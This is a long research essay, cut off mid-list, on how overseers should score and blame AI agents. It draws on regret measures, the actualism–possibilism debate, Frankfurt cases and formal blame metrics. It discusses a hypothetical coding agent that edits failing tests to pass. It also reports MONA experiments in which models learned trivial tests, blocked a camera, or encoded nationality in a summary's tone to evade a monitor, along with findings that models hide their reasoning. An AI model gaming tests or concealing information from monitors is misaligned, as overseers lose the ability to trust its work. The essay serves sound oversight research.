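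This replaces the choice in each round but keeps the history before it, so it holds the opponent's moves fixed. The opponent is whoever or whatever sets the payoffs, and it need not be hostile. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret instead:

max over y of Σₜ [uₜ(y, …, y) − uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)].

Here the program makes choice y from the beginning, and the opponent responds to that. (They write both measures in terms of expected losses.)

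Suppose a reviewer trusts the coding agent if it reported the failure in the previous run and distrusts it if it edited the test. The reviewer starts out trusting, and the payoffs are as follows:

| | Reviewer trusts the agent | Reviewer distrusts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports | 3 | 0 |
| Agent edits | 4 | 1 |

Over 100 runs, an agent that always reports earns 300. An agent that always edits earns 4 in the first run and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 103.

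Standard regret, which holds the reviewer's behaviour fixed, favours the agent that edits. The reviewer trusted the reporting agent in all 100 runs, so edits would have earned that agent 400, and its regret is 400 − 300 = 100. The editing agent's regret is 0, because reports would have earned it only 3 given how the reviewer treated it. Policy regret favours the agent that reports. It is 0 for that agent and 300 − 103 = 197 for the agent that edits.

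Arora and colleagues object that the standard baseline describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the program's real choices while the program "somehow manages to secretly play" different ones. They add that a program can lower its standard regret by making the alternatives look bad. The editing agent does this, because its own edits lost the reviewer's trust and made reports worthless.

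No mixture of reports and edits keeps both standard regret and policy regret low in this example. Each report adds 1 to standard regret, measured against always editing, and each edit adds about 2 to policy regret. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that such conflicts can arise even when the opponent remembers only a few moves. They also show that the conflict disappears when both sides use learning programs that have low standard regret and react only slightly to the other side's last few moves. The reviewer doesn't meet the second condition, because a single edit completely changes its response.

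The two measures correspond to the two sides of the debate over Newcomb's problem. If an agent faces the boxes every day and the predictor relies on its past choices, standard regret holds each day's boxes fixed and so increases by $1,000 whenever the agent takes only one. Policy regret also takes into account the millions that the predictor would have withheld from an agent that always took both.

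### How long the other side remembers

Policy regret is the better measure of what the coding agent could have earned, but no program can keep it low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that never forgets the first move. If the coding agent is at least as likely to edit as to report in its first run, the opponent can be a reviewer who distrusts it in every later run after a first edit and trusts it in every later run after a first report. The agent then has at least a one-half chance of losing something in every later run, whatever it does afterwards. Always reporting would have avoided the loss. If the agent is more likely to start with a report, a reviewer with the opposite preference causes the same loss.

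In the proof, later payoffs depend only on the first move. Policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while standard regret stays at zero. An agent with high policy regret is therefore not always at fault, since it may have had no way to know which first move the reviewer would punish.

The situation improves if the opponent remembers at most m earlier choices. Arora and colleagues take any program whose standard regret over J rounds is at most R(J). They make it repeat each choice for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and then show it only the average result. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, policy regret over T rounds is at most

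τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the original program's regret multiplied by the length of a batch. The second term covers the first m rounds of each batch, when the opponent is still reacting to earlier choices. The third term covers an incomplete batch at the end.

A good program for choosing among a fixed number of options has a standard regret of about √J. With batches of about T^(1/3) rounds, its policy regret then grows no faster than T^(2/3). For a million rounds and an opponent that remembers one choice, each batch lasts 100 rounds and the bound, ignoring constants, is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, about 2% of the highest possible total payoff. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues cite a later proof that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate in this setting, where the program sees only the payoff of the choice it made.

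### Opponents that respond to strategies

A fixed action is a crude alternative, because a sensible agent would also respond to the reviewer. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a strategy that depends on the history and changes over time. In the paper's version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 each per round. This counts as a failure under standard regret, and players who minimise standard regret end up defecting against each other for 0.2 each. The copying strategy counts as a success under the measure the paper proposes.

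They also prove that regret of this kind can stay low only if the alternative strategy doesn't change too quickly and neither it nor the opponents have perfect recall. Limiting everyone's memory to the last round isn't enough, because players can store information in their moves. For example, a reviewer who remembers only the last run, including its own verdict, can keep punishing an old failure forever by repeating that verdict. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of earlier rounds fades exponentially.

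*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) comes closest to modeling an opponent that can predict the agent. The opponent responds to the agent's last m policies, including the current one, so with m = 1 it acts like a predictor that reads the policy. Arora gives an algorithm whose policy regret grows as about √T and proves that no algorithm can achieve a slower rate. This improves on T^(2/3) because the opponent follows one unchanging rule, which the algorithm can learn. The result also requires that the opponent's response change smoothly with the policy and that the agent's observations reveal enough about the hidden state of the world.

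The algorithm follows one policy for many episodes at a time. After each change of policy, it discards the first few episodes, when the opponent is still adjusting. It drops the policy as soon as the results contradict the model used to choose it. Without that check, it could follow a badly chosen policy for a large share of the episodes. The predictor that Bell and colleagues describe also responds smoothly to the policy. If Arora's other conditions hold there too, an agent with this guarantee must learn to take one box almost every time, whereas a value-based learner moves towards taking both.

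Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, apply policy regret to language agents that write down lessons from earlier tasks and reuse them. They compare the agent with other complete procedures, each run on the history it would have produced itself, so an alternative can't use a lesson just because the real agent wrote it down. They give conditions under which the agent's average shortfall shrinks to zero, and they checked the proofs with the program Lean. An overseer would still have to show that a particular agent meets those conditions.

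*Where Should Learning Live?* (2026), which also studies agents that adapt as they work, defines its counterfactuals by rerunning everything that could respond to the agent, including which tasks are chosen and how users behave. The paper adds that this definition "supplies no evaluation oracle": the overseer can use it to understand what the comparison means, but not to find out how the alternative would have turned out.

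An overseer with a log of 100 edits sees the reviewer trust the agent only once, before the first edit, so it can't work out that constant reporting would have earned 300 unless it knows how the reviewer responds to reports. The overseer could force the agent to report in one run, but that run would earn 0 instead of 1. The benefit would appear only in the next run, when the reviewer would trust the agent again and an edit would earn 4.

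## Whether a forecast of later failures changes what the agent should do now

The value of a report that wins back the reviewer's trust depends on what the coding agent does next. An overseer who can predict the agent may already know that it will go straight back to editing tests. Should the overseer score the report by what the agent will do with that trust, or by what it could do? Philosophers have argued about this question since the 1970s, mostly using the example of a professor who procrastinates.

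### Professor Procrastinate

In the version that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986, Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it, although he would be able to. If he declines, the next best person will write a decent review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original case to Holly Smith.

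In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, the philosopher Douglas Portmore assigns values to the outcomes in a similar case, and the same values fit this one. Accepting and writing the review is worth 100, declining is worth 75, and accepting without writing it is worth −100.

Under actualism, an option is as good as what would actually happen if the agent took it. Under possibilism, the agent should take an option if it is part of the best course of action available, even if the agent wouldn't complete that course.

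| | Accept | Decline | What he should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actualism | −100 | 75 | Decline |
| Possibilism | 100 | 75 | Accept |

Both sides agree that he can write the review, but they disagree about whether this counts in favour of accepting, given that he won't write it.

An uncertain forecast can change only the actualist's verdict. If the professor would write the review with probability p, accepting is worth 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100. That exceeds the 75 from declining only if p is above 87.5%. The possibilist gives the same verdict at any p, as long as the professor is able to write the review.

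The coding agent can face the same choice. Suppose it could switch off a failing test, rebuild the faulty module and switch the test back on, which would be worth 100. Reporting the failure is worth 75. The overseer predicts that if the agent switched the test off, it would never switch it back on, which is worth −100. The overseer has to decide whether to approve of switching the test off.

### What an informed friend would advise

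The main argument for actualism is that possibilism can require a step that leads to the worst result. If the professor accepts today, as possibilism requires, the book gets no review. A friend who knew his habits would tell him to decline. Possibilism would still require him to accept, however terrible the result would be.

Possibilists answer that he has two obligations of different kinds. He ought to accept and write the review, and if he isn't going to write it, he ought to decline. As for the friend, the philosopher Fred Feldman replies that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right.

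Portmore makes the same separation in a manuscript quoted in *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), a blog post that defends actualism. He says that what we should advise depends on the best that we can do, while what the professor should do depends on the best that he can do. The post replies that advice is irrelevant. It argues that a well-meaning observer who knew the professor would be exasperated to see him accept, which suggests that accepting was a bad decision. This argument is weaker than it looks, because possibilists already grant that declining would turn out better.

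An overseer who scores an agent to train it is in the friend's position. The overseer can score the report higher because doing so will have the better result, and still believe that the agent ought to have switched off the test, repaired the module and switched the test back on.

The main argument against actualism is that it lets a bad disposition excuse a bad choice. Under actualism, the only reason the professor has no duty to accept is that he is the kind of person who wouldn't write the review. In a harsher example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but will kill nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. Actualism implies that he should kill one person today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day.

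Jackson and Pargetter soften this by letting the answer depend on which options are being compared. The professor ought to accept and write if the options are whole courses of action, but he ought to decline if the options are only accepting or declining today. The drawback is that he ought to accept and write, yet ought not to accept.

Possibilism can also be too lenient. The encyclopedia describes Andy, who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Since he could give the money without reading anything, possibilism permits him to play video games tonight instead. Likewise, it permits a coding agent to skip leaving itself a reminder to restore the test, even if the agent would restore the test only with the reminder.

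An overseer with a predictor also has to avoid a crude form of actualism, which compares an action only with what the agent would otherwise do. In Portmore's example, Alice is about to give a rival a glass of arsenic. A glass of drain cleaner would injure the rival without killing her, so on this view Alice ought to serve it. The same reasoning implies that she ought to serve bleach and that she ought to serve ammonia, although she has only one glass. The remedy is to compare each action with everything she could do, including serving water. An overseer makes the same mistake if it compares editing a test only with what it predicts the agent would otherwise do, which is delete the whole test suite.

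### Later acts that the agent can secure now

The blog post's deeper objection is that possibilists confuse what the professor will control later with what he controls now. Portmore replies in the comments that people sometimes control their later acts now, by making up their minds. Securitism, a position between possibilism and actualism, is based on this point. It counts a later act as open to the agent only if some intention the agent could form now would lead to it.

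Portmore contrasts Procrastinate with a second professor, Malice, who dislikes the book's author and is going to accept the invitation intending to write an unfair review. Unlike Procrastinate, Malice always does what he intends, so if he decided today to write a fair review, he would write one. The payoffs are the same as before, and an actualist who asks only whether to accept has to treat the two men alike. On the securitist view, Malice should accept and write a fair review, while Procrastinate should decline if he would fail to write the review no matter what he resolved today.

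Portmore argues that nobody should treat a fact as fixed if the choice they are making can still change it. Suppose Katia is going to kill a police officer for his gun, and the officer's brother will then come after her. She can't use her future need for the gun against the brother to argue that she ought to kill the officer.

Cohen and Timmerman (2016) raise a related objection in *Actualism Has Control Issues*. Suzy, a sadistic doctor, can cure her patient completely with two shots of one drug or partly with two shots of another. With any other treatment he dies. She is going to give him nothing. If she gave the first shot of the complete cure, she would withhold the second, but she would finish the partial cure if she started it. An actualist concludes that she should start the partial cure. The actualist sets aside that she won't give any first shot but takes into account that she wouldn't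 give the second shot of the complete cure, although she controls both equally. Cohen and Timmerman propose comparing only the courses of action that her present intentions could bring about. She should give the complete cure if her present intentions can determine whether she gives both shots, and start the partial cure if they can determine only whether she gives the first.

Securitism also avoids some impossible demands. In another of Portmore's cases, a thousand people will die unless Safar enters the right seven-digit code into a safe. He can press each correct key when its turn comes, but he can keep only one digit in mind at a time, and nobody will prompt him. Traditional possibilists have to say he ought to open the safe. Portmore finds this absurd, because nothing Safar could think or intend now would open it.

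Critics reply that securitism still excuses people whose vices are strong enough to defeat any resolution they make today. Its defenders accept this. They think that when we can't settle now what we will do later, we should treat our future conduct as we treat other people's.

To apply securitism, an overseer has to know what the agent would do later if it now intended something else, which a forecast of its actual behavior doesn't show. The overseer could give the agent a plan that ends with restoring the test and see whether the agent follows it. But language models often override sentences that researchers insert into their reasoning, so an agent that dropped the inserted plan might still have carried out one it made itself.

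### Scoring one step of a longer plan

Overseers who train agents step by step have to make the same choice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method from Google DeepMind called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to spend one step setting up a trick that pays off later. MONA trains each action a in a situation s only on

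rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. To estimate that, the overseer has to assume something about how the task will continue. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to do it, of which three matter most here:

| How the overseer fills in the rest | What it rewards | Where it fails |
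|---|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself | Steps the overseer could put to good use | Good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out get no credit |
| Forecasts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Steps whose benefit the overseer can foresee | Good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand get no credit |
| Simulates the agent to the end | Steps that lead to a high final score | Tricks that raise the score get credit too |

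The first method resembles possibilism, except that it goes by the overseer's abilities instead of the agent's. The other two are closer to actualism.

The choice affects what the agent learns. Suppose the overseer scores the coding agent's first step as if the test will be restored later. Switching the test off then scores 100 and reporting scores 75, so the agent learns to switch it off. At the last step, restoring the test scores 100 and leaving it off scores −100. An agent that learns both lessons scores 100, but one that learns only the first scores −100. If the overseer instead uses its forecast of the agent's present habits, switching the test off scores −100 and the agent learns to report. This is safer, but it can keep the bad habit in place, because the agent reaches the step where it could learn to restore the test only if it still occasionally switches one off.

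A theorem in the paper supports the fixed standard. Let V(s′) be the reward an expert could expect to collect from the next situation s′ onwards. If the overseer uses the expected value of V(s′) as its approval, training selects the action with the highest

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

An agent that does this at every step collects at least as much reward on average as the expert, and the maximum possible if the expert is optimal. The proof assumes that training succeeds at every step, and this assumption fails when the agent learns to switch tests off but not to restore them.

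Farquhar and colleagues tried this kind of approval in a small grid world. The agent earns 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that blocks the camera with a box can push in both. The approval came from a policy that behaves as intended. The MONA agent learned to push in one box, while agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera. In another run, the agent started out always blocking the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so.

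### Forecasts that bring the trick back

In two experiments with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, the overseer used a rough version of the second method. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA passed fewer of its own tests but did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

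In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model reached about that level. The model with ordinary training scored higher because it had learned to describe English applicants' finances in a more negative tone than Welsh applicants'. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

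Farquhar and colleagues then tried approval based on simulation. A model that was frozen during training read each summary and made the decision, and the summary was scored on the result. The agent was still trained on one step at a time, but it again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. It did not need to coordinate with its own later step, because the frozen model responded to the tone anyway. They warn that human overseers who finish the task themselves could be influenced in the same way.

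A good enough forecast can cause the same problem without any simulation. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer that uses a prediction market to set its approval. Traders notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer then rewards the summary without knowing why it will succeed. An overseer who can predict an agent's final score has this problem whenever the score is flawed. Oesterheld advised overseers to score a choice before seeing its outcome, but this doesn't protect them if they can already predict it.

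Farquhar and colleagues advise overseers to approve a step only as far as they can see why it helps. This can lead them to score good steps too low. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer following this advice would have given the move a low score. The overseer would also still miss tricks that fit into a single step, such as a fake fix that recognises the test's input.

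## Blame, hindsight and what the agent could have known

An overseer can give a step a low score to discourage it without blaming the agent for taking it. Blame seems to require that the agent had a choice. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) discusses the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Under this principle, if a perfect forecast meant that the agent had no alternative, an overseer could never justifiably blame an agent it predicted perfectly. Frankfurt argues that the principle is false, and his counterexample includes an observer who can foresee a choice.

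### An observer who never has to act

Jones is about to decide whether to do something Black wants him to do. Black can tell which way Jones is leaning, perhaps because Jones's face has always twitched before one choice and never before the other. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would use a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to change his decision. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do it, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

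Frankfurt explains this by pointing out that Jones's lack of alternatives had no influence on what he did. He proposes a narrower principle, under which a person is not responsible for an action if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

The main reply comes from the philosophers David Widerker and Robert Kane. Black needs a sign that reveals the choice before Jones makes it. If the sign guarantees the choice, something has already determined what Jones will do, and anyone who thinks this rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If it does not, Jones can still choose differently, so he has an alternative. Robb and Mele (1998), in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases*, built a new case to escape this objection. But Cain (2014) calls the objection the most pressing difficulty for cases that rely on a prior sign, and Lockie (2014), in *Three Recent Frankfurt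 Cases*, reports that some combination of this and other replies is widely accepted.

In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Vihvelin gives a different reply that bears more directly on prediction, arguing that Black takes nothing away from Jones unless Black intervenes. Suppose someone bets that a coin will land tails. Every morning Black predicts how the coin will land that evening, and he rigs it only if it would otherwise land tails. Today he foresees heads and does nothing. The coin lands heads, and the person who bet on tails has lost fairly, because the coin had a 50% chance of landing tails. Anyone who knows about Black can be sure that the coin will never land tails, but it doesn't follow that the coin is unable to land tails.

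The argument is easiest to accept for a coin that involves real chance. A program that always gives the same output for the same input involves no real chance, so an overseer would need another account of what it "could" have done. Vihvelin thinks such an account is possible but admits it is not easy to give.

An overseer who only predicts the agent does less than Black, who was ready to interfere. Frankfurt and Vihvelin disagree about whether Jones had an alternative, but neither would excuse him because somebody foresaw his choice. Widerker and Kane are concerned with what determined the choice, not who knew about it. The overseer's basis for the prediction can still matter. If the overseer predicted the test edit because the agent's tool for reporting failures was broken, the agent may have edited the test only because it could do nothing else, and Frankfurt's narrower principle would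 excuse it. The principle would not excuse an agent that edited the test because it cared more about finishing quickly.

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) avoids the free will debate by treating any action that results from the correct operation of an AI system's program as under the system's control. Whether the system is responsible then depends on what its action caused and what it believed at the time.

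### Measuring blame from the agent's standpoint

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern measure responsibility by the facts and blame by the agent's beliefs. An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the election, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, no one else would have to switch, so the responsibility of each voter on the winning side is 1.

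The degree of blame is the average responsibility over the situations s that the agent considered possible before acting:

blame = Σₛ P(s) × responsibility in s.

Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks he is as likely as any other to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

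Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, instead compare the action with an alternative. For a harm H, an action a and an alternative b, they calculate how much more likely a makes the harm:

δ = max(0, P(H | do(a)) − P(H | do(b))).

They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of b) / N.

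N is larger than the cost of any action, and the larger it is, the less the cost matters. If several alternatives are available, the one that gives the highest figure counts. In the paper's example, Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Here δ is 1, but the cost is so high that Bob deserves little blame.

Both measures set the action by intervention, so neither depends on how likely the agent was to take it. An overseer who is certain that the agent will edit the test can still calculate them. But being able to calculate them doesn't prove that the agent could have acted differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents always have choices.

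In cases like Frankfurt's, the second measure depends heavily on whose standpoint is used. Suppose John Wilkes Booth had a backup who would have killed Lincoln if Booth had not. For someone who knows about the backup, δ is 0, because Lincoln dies whatever Booth does. For Booth, who believes he is acting alone, δ is close to 1, so he is to blame under the formula, as most people would say he is.

Booth would escape blame under this formula if he knew about the backup, which seems wrong. Beckers discusses two snipers whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death, but each is clearly responsible. Beckers therefore requires an agent to minimise the probability of the harm and then, if possible, the probability of being its cause. A sniper who knows the other will shoot anyway still does better on the second requirement by holding his fire.

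In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2018) make blame depend on whether the agent knew how to prevent the harm. In their example, a truck whose brakes have failed is approaching a junction. A driver on the other road must either slow down or speed up to avoid it, but she doesn't know the truck's speed, so she can't tell which. She slows down and they collide. Speeding up would have saved her, but she isn't to blame because she had no way to know that. A self-driving car that received the truck's speed by radio and slowed down anyway would be to blame. Formally, an agent knows how to prevent a harm if a single course of action would prevent it in every situation that the agent can't distinguish from the real one.

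### The same edit on different beliefs

Suppose the coding agent is 95% sure that a failing test is out of date, and it edits the test. The edit is harmless if the agent is right, but hides a bug that will overcharge customers if it is wrong. The only alternative is to report the failure, which would lead someone to fix the bug. Reporting costs the agent 20 more than editing, and N is 100, so the extra cost reduces any blame by a fifth.

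The bug turns out to be real. One overseer knows only that. Another also has a predictor, which gives a 90% chance that the agent would have edited the test in its next run anyway, before anybody read the report. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives very different results:

| Beliefs used | Chance of harm if the agent edits | Chance of harm if it reports | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
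| The agent's | 5% | 0% | 0.04 |
| Those of an overseer who knows the bug is real | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Those of an overseer who also predicts the next run | 100% | 90% | 0.08 |

Knowing about the bug makes the agent look twenty times as blameworthy. Taking the forecast into account then removes most of that blame, because the agent's bad habit would have made its report nearly useless. Actualism has the same weakness when it lets a bad disposition excuse a bad choice.

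Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice a similar problem with fishermen who exhaust a fishery. If each is sure the others will overfish, none could have made much difference, and each gets little blame. They suggest also judging the fishermen as a single agent, who could have saved the fishery. An overseer could treat the coding agent's runs in the same way. If the agent had not edited the test in any run, customers would have paid the right price, so δ is 1 again.

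Chockler and Halpern's measure gives 0.05 on the agent's beliefs and 1 for an overseer who knows about the bug. It stays at 1 when the overseer adds the forecast. Their definition allows the overseer to hold fixed the fact that the second edit never happened, and the harm then depends on the first. (They also consider a version that excludes unreasonable suppositions, and an overseer might exclude this one.)

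A judgement based only on what the agent knew can still be harsh. On Naumov and Tao's definition, the agent is to blame because it knew that a report would prevent the harm whether or not the test was out of date. The definition doesn't involve probabilities, so the agent would be equally to blame if it had been 99.99% sure that the edit was safe.

The agent's actual beliefs are not always the right ones for judging blame. A doctor may prescribe a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor never considered that the drug could kill, Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns no blame based on the doctor's actual beliefs. If the danger was well documented, a lawyer can argue for using the beliefs the doctor would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. Based on those beliefs, the blame is high. Different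 legal theories have used the beliefs a person had before acting, those the person should have had, and those the person had afterwards.

The same argument applies to a coding agent that ignored a comment explaining the test. But the overseer already knows what there was to find when deciding what a careful agent would have found.

### How people judge after the outcome

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported that people who know an outcome consider it more predictable than it was. Later work on this hindsight bias measures several effects, which do not always occur together. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), participants rated how foreseeable and how inevitable an outcome was, before and after they learned it. Foreseeability ratings fell by 12.6 points and inevitability ratings by 8.5, the opposite of the usual bias. But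 when participants recalled what they had expected, their answers moved 7.2 points towards what had happened. An overseer could therefore believe that an outcome was hard to foresee and still misremember its forecast, so it would be safer to write the forecast down before the run.

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 by asking 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions, some of which differed only in who made the decision and whether it succeeded. On average, ratings were 0.21 to 0.53 standard deviations higher after a success. Each student saw both outcomes, and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller.

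Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one outcome. In the scenario, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants rated the decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When a physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The difference between success and failure was about 1.1 standard deviations for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's.

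Most participants didn't think they were making a mistake. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, they gave average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. They may have been using the outcome reading of "should have". The people who said outcomes should not count provide better evidence of a bias, because their ratings still differed with the outcome, against their own rule. The difference was 0.64 standard deviations, although the 95% interval is wide, from 0.21 to 1.08.

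### Lessons that language models draw from bad luck

Language models can make similar mistakes when they review earlier runs. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this in 256 synthetic worlds, each with a recurring task and two tools. A log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the main test, a scripted agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, the log and the result of the last run, and chose a tool for the next run.

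Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, it did so 0.4% of the time, although it had the same log and the same information about the failure. The lesson contained no new evidence about the tools, but it seems to have made one unlucky run outweigh hundreds of others. The lesson had almost no effect in the reverse case, where the worse tool had succeeded by luck. Models chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note.

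Some switches to the worse tool may have been reasonable. In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent, and the effect there was 4.2 percentage points. In the other half it was 18.1 points, but a model could reasonably have taken a recent failure as a sign that the tool had developed a fault. The models also varied widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading the lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

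Nakayashiki tried two corrections. The first told the lesson writer to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, which is essentially Christiano's *ex ante* advice. This reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same instruction after both successes and failures and invited the writer to say if nothing needed to change, which reduced the rate to 3.1%. Under the original instruction, the writer had to suggest ways to recover after a failure, which may have encouraged it to find something to fix. Neither correction worked for every model. Mistral Large 4's rate went from 16.9% to 18.4% with the first and 15.2% with the second.

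### Judges that check the evidence and then ignore it

An evaluator may still make these mistakes when it can check the work itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four language models the full record of an agent's run and tools to inspect the results. The models judged each run, then judged it again with a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note led the models to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct.

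In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run with 99% confidence. When the note said the agent had failed, the judge again confirmed all 200 records but failed the run, writing that it deferred to the expert. Most errors by the two Claude judges followed this pattern. These judges also changed their verdicts more often in runs where they investigated longer, so telling them to look harder may not help.

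Brown and colleagues tested four corrections on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The false note had overturned 18% of its correct verdicts. A note pointing the right way had also corrected 30% of its wrong ones, so they measured both:

| Correction | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Written advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
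| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning prevented the most errors, but it also removed more than half of the useful corrections. Some of that loss may not matter, because only about a third of the useful changes came from better investigation. The warning may also work less well in practice, since the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

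### Knowing the outcome and knowing the policy

All of these experiments concern knowledge of results. The participants who rated the heart operation learned whether it succeeded, but not how the physician usually decides. Nakayashiki varied whether a tool worked, and Brown and colleagues varied a note's description of the finished task. None of the researchers told evaluators how likely the agent had been to make its choice while keeping the result the same, so the experiments don't show whether an overseer's forecast of that choice distorts its judgement of blame.

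An overseer who saw a forecast of the edit might excuse the agent because the edit seemed inevitable, or blame it more because the edit seemed typical of a bad agent. To test for either effect, researchers could show evaluators the same run and result, and tell half of them that a predictor had been 95% sure of the edit. If the agent never saw the forecast and evaluators judge it only by the information it had, both groups should assign the same blame.

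Scoring the choice before seeing its result, as Oesterheld advised, would not help here, because the forecast comes even earlier. To keep the forecast from affecting the score, the company would need to have one person or program run the predictor and another, without access to the forecast, assign the blame.

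## Grading with access to a model's internal activity

One approach is to keep the forecast from whoever assigns blame, so that the agent's internal activity doesn't bias the judgment. Some researchers instead base the grade on that activity, because the text alone can mislead a grader. An agent can give the right answer for a bad reason, and the reasoning it writes down may not be what produced the answer. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), written reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer and can justify a decision after the fact.

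Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let overseers monitor these systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. One test measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A grader who reads only the text of such a solution can see the answer but not the reasoning behind it.

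### A reward built from probes

Checking whether a long answer is factually accurate is slow, because someone has to look up each claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, try to do most of this checking with probes. They rely on earlier findings that a model's activations often carry information about whether a claim is true, even when the model can't put it into words. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, as follows:

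1. Gemma writes long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history.
2. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the checkable claims and labels each one as supported or false with the help of web search. Two probes learn from these labels. One finds the claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be false.
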